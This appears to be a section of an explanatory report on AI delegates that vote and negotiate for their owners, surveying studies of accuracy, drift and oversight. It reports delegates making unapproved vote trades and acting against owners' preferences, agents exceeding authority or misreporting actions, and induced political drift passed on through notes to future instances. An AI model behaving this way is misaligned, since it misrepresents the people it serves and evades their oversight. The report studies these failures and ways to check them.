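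Giving each absent voter a delegate trained on her past votes largely restored the results of full turnout. This stopped working when voters missed more than about half of the rounds, because the delegates then had too few votes to learn from.

However, these delegates were simple statistical models, not language models. They estimated how much weight each voter gave to features such as cost, and had no political defaults. The random errors in the simulated voters' choices also averaged zero. The simulation shows that A-type delegates can make up for low turnout, but not what B-type delegates would do.

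*Generative AI Voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2024) tested how well GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Llama3-8B could reproduce real votes from a description of each voter's background and political interests. Agreement between the models' ballots and the voters' own, measured by comparing the options in pairs, was 82% for US elections with two choices. It fell to 27% in a survey with five projects and 5% in a budget vote in the Swiss town of Aarau, where residents chose among 33 local projects.

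The group results were much closer to the real ones, especially under two proportional voting rules, where agreement averaged 69%. These rules spread the budget so that different groups of voters each get some projects they want. Agreement was considerably lower under the usual rule, which funds the most popular projects until the money runs out.

The models could have done this without understanding what Aarau's residents wanted. The proportional method the town used tends to fund many cheap projects that need little support, so its results change little when the votes do. With 80% of the real voters missing, 84% of the winning projects stayed the same. As in the committee example for Jarrett and colleagues' outcome test, the procedure can hide a delegate's mistakes, which is useful for the town but doesn't help a resident whose own ballot was wrong.

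The models in the Brazilian test also seemed to predict the views of groups better than those of individuals. Gudiño and colleagues used a random 5% of the volunteers, about 13 people, to estimate how popular each of the 67 policies was. This sample alone accounted for about 30% of the variation in popularity. Adding a model's predictions for a fifth of the remaining volunteers raised this to about 75%. With a sample of 25%, the improvement was only 7 to 10 percentage points.

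Good results for groups may not carry over to new questions. Morris, Leff and Enns found in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* that twins came within about two points of a real poll on Donald Trump's approval and on which party people would vote for in Congress. On newer or less prominent questions, the error reached 12.8 points. Their publisher, Verasight, runs surveys of real people and so has an interest in the answer, but the pattern is plausible because training data contain many polls about Trump and probably none about a topic like next year's water bond.

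### Legislators' 66% and delegates' 62%

The delegates matched their owners' votes 62% of the time. Matsusaka found that state legislators agreed with their district's majority 66% of the time, but this doesn't show that legislators are more faithful, because if districts divide 60 to 40, they agree with the average constituent about 53% of the time.

Comparing 62% with 53% isn't fair either. The laws Matsusaka studied were controversial enough that opponents collected thousands of signatures against them, and the voters had usually heard a campaign before casting a secret ballot that counted. The students answered a survey about proposals at companies whose shares they didn't own. Nobody knows whether Hall's delegates would have done better or worse on Matsusaka's laws.

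The size of the majority affects the comparison as well. Suppose the students had divided 70 to 30 on every proposal. One representative who always voted with the class majority would have matched the average student 70% of the time, well above the personal delegates' 62%. A representative who followed the majority only 66% of the time would have matched

0.66 × 70% + 0.34 × 30% = 56%

The delegates would have matched class members' votes more often than a typical legislator, but less often than one who always voted with the class majority. If the class had divided 55 to 45, the delegates would have done better than both. Personal delegates are most useful when a group is closely divided, because a single representative can then satisfy only slightly more than half of its members.

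A proper comparison would use the same people and the same questions for every kind of representative. Owners would record their votes privately, and the tester would count how often each owner's votes matched those of her delegate, her legislator, a simple guess based on her party, and the model without her profile. The Stanford proposals came from real companies, so Hall's team could run a version of this test by checking how often ISS's recommendations, or a large fund's votes, matched each student's votes.

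## What delegates do unsupervised, and whether owners correct them

Researchers have mostly studied unsupervised delegates in small experiments, watching what the delegates do and then asking the owners what they thought. These experiments can show which offers a delegate accepts, which discussions it joins and how hard it argues, which a match rate doesn't measure.

### Trading votes in a classroom

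Free Systems reports that in the Stanford class's simulated legislature, one delegate sold its vote on the proposal its owner cared about least, then spent the tokens on the other two proposals. Trading votes across issues like this is called logrolling. The owner, a student, ended up with the most tokens in the class and said this trade was the part of the run that best reflected his preferences. Nobody had told the delegate to trade this way, and Free Systems accepts that it may have been a fluke.

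A voting test could count that sale as an error. To see why it might still serve the owner, suppose that winning proposal A is worth 1 point to him and winning proposal B is worth 6. Selling his vote on A lowers his chance of winning it by 10 percentage points, and spending the tokens on B raises his chance there by 10 points:

gain = 0.1 × 6 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.5

If the values were reversed, so that he cared about A more than B, the same trade would leave him 0.5 worse off. His yes-or-no answers would be the same in both cases, so a delegate with only those answers can't tell whether a trade is good or bad for him.

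Other delegates did worse. One voted against all of its owner's preferences, found nobody to make a deal with, and gave no clear reason. Another switched sides on the proposal its owner cared about most. The owner suspected she had told it her views without giving it enough to defend them under pressure.

Many delegates also paid others that already supported them. A proposal needs 16 of the 30 votes, so a delegate that can count on 14 needs two more. Paying any of the 14 wastes tokens unless a rival is about to buy that vote. Free Systems couldn't tell whether the delegates reasoned badly about strategy, misunderstood majority voting, or behaved oddly because they were in a group.

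Owners can supply some of what was missing. A student could rank the proposals by importance and name one vote the delegate must never sell, and ordinary software could enforce that limit. She would find it harder to list in advance every deal she would refuse.

This was a single run on a small model. A longer experiment by Hall went wrong in a different way. He gave a group of Claude agents conflicting goals and a shared budget, and encouraged them to write their own constitution. After twelve sessions the constitution had grown from under 200 words to almost 10,000, and nearly all the agents' debates were about procedural amendments.

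### Opinions written without the owner

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website of the same name where agents take part in discussions for their owners. Each agent interviews its owner and keeps a written memory of her views. On a schedule she sets, it looks through the open discussions and joins those where it judges that memory to be sufficient. It then writes an opinion in her name and ranks the statements that agents have proposed as a common position. She may not know that the discussion exists. If she sends the agent to a particular discussion instead, it first interviews her about the topic.

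Low and colleagues scored how similar in meaning the opinions within each discussion were. The highest possible score for two opinions was 1.

| How the agent produced the opinion | Average similarity | Number of opinions |
|---|---|---|
| From memory, without the owner | 0.745 | 766 |
| By an agent running outside the platform | 0.747 | 107 |
| After an interview on the topic | 0.649 | 33 |

In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote without their owners began with "Technical safety governance is", although nearly all of those agents had a substantial memory to draw on. Opinions from the outside agents, which could run on other models, were just as similar, so the cause is probably not a quirk of one model.

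Agents with longer memories did not write more distinctive opinions. If anything, their opinions were slightly more like everyone else's (a correlation of +0.15). Fuller profiles did help in Park and colleagues' study, probably because they covered many of the test's subjects. A long HABERMOLT memory, by contrast, may contain nothing about the topic being discussed.

Similar opinions may still be accurate, since the owners may have agreed with one another. People who choose a topic and are interviewed about it may also have more unusual views than people who let their agents write unsupervised, and only 33 opinions came from interviews. A better test would have each owner's agent write one opinion from memory and another after interviewing her, then ask her which was closer to her view.

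Interviews can distort views too. Low and Duys, in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, give the example of a ban on social media for children under 15. A parent leans towards the ban when asked how worried she is about children's mental health online, but against it when asked whether the state should decide what teenagers do online.

### Whether work changes a delegate's views

A delegate's views or conduct may also drift over months of work because of what it encounters. *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, a Free Systems experiment, tested this in 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model played "Worker C", one of four workers summarising a technical document. In half the sessions, a manager quickly accepted the summary and gave clear feedback. In the other half, the manager rejected adequate work five or six times, saying only that it still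 didn't fully meet the requirements. The experiment also varied the pay, the manager's manners and the threat of replacement. Afterwards, each model answered a political survey on a scale from 1 to 7.

Repeated rejection lowered the models' stated faith in the system by about 2 to 5% of the scale. The biggest change was in agreement that society needs radical restructuring. Pay and politeness made little difference. The effect of rejection was largest in Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 0.6 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average session after repeated rejection would show less faith in the system than about 73% of the sessions with easy work.

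The shift could outlast the session. In a smaller follow-up of 320 sessions, models wrote notes for future instances of themselves. Models that began new sessions with notes from rejected workers showed the same loss of faith, even though their own work was easy. The notes mostly described working conditions and rarely mentioned politics, so an owner who searched them for political opinions would have found little to delete.

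On the scale used for Tom's delegate, where anything above 50 is a yes, a shift of 2 to 5 points could change only close decisions, such as one at 52. The experiment didn't test whether a delegate's votes would change, because the models had no owner's profile and gave their own views. Newer models have since replaced all three. The older models also showed awareness of being studied in some of their writing, so they may act differently in real work.

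One explanation is role-play. Models learn from text containing many complaints by people with thankless jobs, and a model given similar work may respond as one of those workers would. If so, it makes little sense to call the model radicalised, but a delegate that voted in that role could still misrepresent its owner.

An owner could easily recreate the experiment by accident. If she sends back a recommendation five times with "not quite right", she is treating her delegate much as the manager treated Worker C. She would do better to say what was wrong, which the delegate needs to know anyway. She could also start each ballot from the saved profile, without notes from earlier work. This would stop the notes from passing on a shift, but the delegate would lose any useful lessons in them.

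### Influence that depends on the instructions

Some delegates may serve their owners better than others in a discussion, even when they all know their owners' views equally well. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,947 simulated discussions run at Google DeepMind. In each one, five agents representing invented people divided a budget among four AI policy priorities. Another AI drafted the group's budget and revised it as they spoke.

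The researchers measured a person's influence by how close the final budget was to the one she wanted:

similarity = 100 − ½ × (sum of the differences on the four priorities)

Suppose she wants to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group gives each priority 25. The differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15, which add up to 40, so the similarity is 80.

People got more of what they wanted when they told their agents to write longer messages, be less cooperative, or state their preferences in numbers. They also did better when their agents spoke later in each round. Telling an agent to argue more analytically made no significant difference. Claude Opus 5 got more influence for the people it represented than the other four models did, and Mistral Large got less.

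A second run of 6,000 discussions, using only Google's Gemini models, shows how large these effects are. The final budget was 75.0 points similar to what a represented person wanted, while budgets from groups she had no part in were 68.8 points similar. Having an agent in the discussion was therefore worth about 6.2 points. Every ten extra words per message added 0.36 points, so going from 5 words to 100 added

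9.5 × 0.36 = 3.4 points

Going from the most to the least cooperative setting added about 3.1 points, more than half the value of having an agent there at all.

If every owner learned this, the advantages would largely cancel out and discussions would become longer and ruder. Anthis and colleagues suggest giving each agent a speaking budget. A platform could also set a fixed message length, which would be easier to enforce than politeness.

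Anthis and colleagues then ran an experiment with 746 Americans. Each person tried three processes in random order: joining a discussion with four AI agents, sending an agent to speak for them, and giving an interview to a single AI that wrote the budget alone. On a scale from 1 to 10, average satisfaction was 7.6 for joining in person, 6.9 for sending an agent and 6.1 for the single AI.

Participants generally thought their agents had represented them accurately and hadn't said anything they wouldn't say. Some still disliked the experience, and one wrote, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled". Perceived accuracy explained almost none of participants' preference for speaking themselves, so a more accurate agent might not reduce that preference. Participants also changed their own budgets slightly more after joining a discussion (15.4 points) than after sending an agent (13.9), so owners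 who send an agent may miss arguments that would have changed their minds.

*I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It* shows that outsiders can also sway a delegate by how they word a proposal.

### Owners who don't notice a bad bargain

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) suggests that owners often can't tell when a delegate has served them badly. If so, their satisfaction is weak evidence that it served them well. Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees for less than ten minutes each, and their agents then bought and sold the employees' belongings without asking for approval. In the market whose trades were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

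The researchers also ran three other versions of the market for comparison. In two of the four versions, each employee had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of the more capable Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, and Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

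Owners rated the fairness of Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06, on a scale where 4 was fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time. These owners saw the results of all four markets before ranking them, whereas the owner of a political delegate would see only the deal it made.

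The volunteers all worked at Anthropic, which profits when customers choose its larger models. Some may also not have cared about a few dollars. Still, prices are easier to compare than political compromises. If Nora's delegate accepted three-storey apartments in exchange for a park, she would have no second market where she could see that another delegate had got the park without conceding anything.

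Unlike the uncooperative agents in the budget discussions, agents with aggressive instructions didn't get significantly better prices. This may be because a buyer in a market can walk away, while the AI that drafts a common budget has to consider everyone. An owner can't assume instructions that work in one setting will work in another.

### Trust that comes from helping to build the delegate

Owners could check their delegates more closely while building them, but this may make them trust the delegates too much. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) worked with 12 people in the UK to build agents to represent them on household energy. Each person filled in a survey, corrected the description an AI wrote from it, and compared the agent's answers with their own in three test scenarios. When the answers differed too much, the software revised the description and ran the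 test again.

Ten of the 12 owners strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well. Fell then gave the owners and their agents new scenarios separately, and their answers matched only in part. The agents never chose "neither", although some owners did, and the agents gave "strong" answers more often. One scenario was a proposal to charge electric cars more slowly when renewable power is scarce. Whenever an owner and agent took opposite sides on it, the agent was in favour and the owner against. The owners worried about needing their cars in a hurry, but the interviews hadn't covered cars, so the agents relied on general principles.

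The agents did best on questions where most owners agreed with one another. On those questions, an agent could be right without knowing much about its owner, and the owner could not tell because she saw only her own agent.

Fell calls the process an "overtrust engine". Owners had mostly seen their agents succeed, since someone fixed the failures during the interview. People also tend to like things they helped make and to find vague descriptions of themselves accurate. Several owners preferred the agent's answer to their own. One man opposed automated control of appliances until he read his agent's answer and decided that his real objection was to control by outsiders. The agent may have helped him understand his own view or talked him into a new one.

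The study can't show how common overtrust is, because it had only 12 participants. People's answers about energy tariffs may also change from one week to the next, which would explain part of the mismatch. But the study still gives a reason to doubt the high accuracy ratings in the DeepMind experiment, where people also judged agents that had just interviewed them.

### Errors without a warning sign

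Programmers who check an AI's work face a similar problem, and their mistakes are easier to score. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with an AI agent. In some tasks the agent's code passed the automatic checks despite a hidden defect, and in others it visibly failed them. Participants knew that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code.

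They fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Skilled programmers did better than beginners, but people who often used AI agents did no better than people who rarely did.

A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task right after the failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between, though the second figure comes from just six people. An owner who catches her delegate in an obvious mistake may read its next vote closely and barely read the one after that.

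More serious failures may be harder to spot. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used Reddit posts to identify 23 kinds of failure, such as agents exceeding their authority or misreporting what they had done. The 73 experienced users they surveyed expected the most severe failures to be the hardest to notice. The survey collected opinions and did not test whether users noticed failures, but a delegate that misreports a deal is clearly harder to catch than one that crashes.

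### Owners who don't come back

An owner can notice her agent's mistakes only if she checks what it does. HABERMOLT makes this fairly easy. She can edit her agent's memory, opinions and rankings at any time. Every week, an AI compares the agent's recent actions with its memory of her, and the platform emails her the one the AI judges most likely to misrepresent her. Even so, only 8 of the 91 people whose platform-hosted agents had submitted an opinion had ever revised one.

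Some of the other 83 may have read the opinions and agreed with them. But Low and Duys suspect that most people don't bother to check when the outcome won't change anything, and say that getting them to return is at least as hard as representing them accurately. Higher stakes might help, though Californian voters already have a stake in their ballots and many still skip the votes on judges.

When an owner corrects her agent's memory, it changes what the agent writes in future, but earlier opinions stay as they were unless she finds and edits each one. The more active the agent has been, the more there is to fix. The platform also can't distinguish correcting a mistake from a change of mind, where the old opinion may have matched her views at the time. It could ask her which it is with one extra click.

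### What each check costs

Suppose Nora's delegate handles 40 questions a year and she needs 15 minutes to read one properly. Reading them all would take her ten hours. The table uses invented but plausible numbers to compare four ways she could spend less time.

| Check | What it can detect | What it tends to miss | Nora's time per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind re-votes on 5 questions | Any vote that differs from her own | Rare errors | 75 minutes |
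| Reading the log of all 40 votes, 2 minutes each | Misread proposals, strange deals | Wrong votes with good-sounding reasons | 80 minutes |
| Delegate asks or abstains on 8 uncertain questions | Gaps that the software can recognise | Confident errors | 2 hours if it asks, none if it abstains |
| Approval of 3 high-stakes votes | Errors she spots before the vote counts | Errors in the other 37 votes | 45 minutes |

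**Blind re-votes.** In a blind re-vote, Nora answers a question herself before seeing how her delegate voted. This protects her from being won over by its reasons, which is a risk whenever she reads them first. If the delegate gets a share e of its votes wrong, the chance that n re-votes reveal at least one error is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

If a delegate is wrong on 25% of votes, five re-votes will reveal at least one error 76% of the time. That chance is higher if the software chooses questions where errors are more likely. Delegate B in the earlier example was wrong on 25% of all votes but on 60% of those where its owner disagreed with the model's default. If all five questions came from that group, the chance of finding an error would rise to 99%. The software can't know exactly which questions those are, but it could pick ones where Nora's stated principles suggest a different answer from the default.

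Five re-votes by one owner are too few to measure a delegate's error rate, since the margin of error (one standard error) is about 19 percentage points. If 1,000 owners each did five re-votes, the margin for their delegates' average error rate would be about 0.6 points. A tester could then see whether the errors lean one way, which no single owner can. The tester should probably be independent of the provider, which has little to gain from publishing evidence of a lean.

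Some mismatches will come from Nora's own inconsistency, and she has to read each question as carefully as she would for a real vote. But she can use last year's ballot and correct the profile before her delegate votes on this year's.

Owners need a log of what the delegate read, said and agreed to so they can work out what went wrong, but they can't rely on reading it to notice a problem. The student whose delegate voted against all her preferences watched its private log in real time and still couldn't explain why it voted that way. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which experienced developers took a shortcut, treating an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. Nora might similarly read her delegate's reasons and assume that the vote followed from them.

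Two minutes per vote is probably optimistic too, given how much longer the programmers took when they caught a defect. Software could check every vote against fixed rules and send her only the exceptions. HABERMOLT's weekly email is a version of this, but it compares the agent's actions with the agent's own memory, so it won't reveal errors or omissions in that memory.

A delegate that abstains when it lacks information takes none of its owner's time, and she may lose very little influence. Suppose it is 90% accurate on 70 questions and 55% accurate on another 30. If it votes on all 100, it makes about 7 errors in the first group and 13.5 in the second. Abstaining on the second group removes about two-thirds of the errors. It also gives up 16.5 correct votes, but the 13.5 wrong votes would have cancelled most of those, so the net loss is three votes.

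It is hard to get the delegate to recognise those 30 questions. HABERMOLT's agents were supposed to join only discussions they had enough information about, but they still produced the similar-sounding opinions. Fell's agents never chose "neither". An outside test may work better than the model's own judgement. Hall suggests warning users when small changes in wording flip a recommendation. Software could also run the model with and without Nora's profile, as Tom did, and flag topics where the profile never changes the answer. On some of those topics, though, she may agree with the model's default answer.

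Abstentions need monitoring as well. In the Japanese election test, one model refused right-leaning voters more often than left-leaning ones. A rule that makes delegates abstain on unfamiliar views would likewise make them abstain more often for people with unusual views.

**Approval** is the only one of these checks that always puts a person between the delegate and the vote. It is also popular. All of Fell's participants initially wanted an agent that advised them and acted only with permission. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three and could use an AI in three ways. Afterwards, 44% preferred an adviser whose suggestions they could change, and 19% preferred a delegate that acted alone.

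Yet the adviser didn't make the groups better off. Trades that began with its suggestions created 20% more value than trades people proposed themselves, but players often changed or ignored the suggestions in favour of cautious, even swaps. They had only 60 seconds per turn and spent about ten of them waiting for the AI, which probably discouraged them from studying its advice. Groups with access to the delegate did earn more than groups without AI in an earlier study. The earlier groups averaged 0.537 on a scale where 1 is the best possible result, and the delegate groups earned 0.084 more, but this difference was no longer statistically significant after Zhu and colleagues corrected for making several comparisons.

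The rules of the chip game fixed what every chip was worth, so the researchers could tell when a player had rejected a good trade. Nora's values aren't fixed this way. If she turns down a profitable deal because it seems unfair to renters, she may be expressing the preference her delegate missed. The experiment gives more reason to avoid rushed approvals than to abandon approval altogether.

She should therefore require her own approval for only a few votes and give each one enough time. These could include bonds above a certain amount, any binding deal, and the issues she ranked as most important. She should set these rules herself, because the delegate could misjudge which votes are important. The software could ask for her answer on each vote before showing the delegate's, which would make the approval a blind re-vote.

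Zhu and colleagues also suggest veto windows, in which the delegate goes ahead unless its owner objects in time. These take less attention than approvals, but they depend on owners checking what the delegate plans to do. Judging by HABERMOLT's record, most of Nora's windows would close before she opened the email, and the provider couldn't reasonably count her silence as consent.
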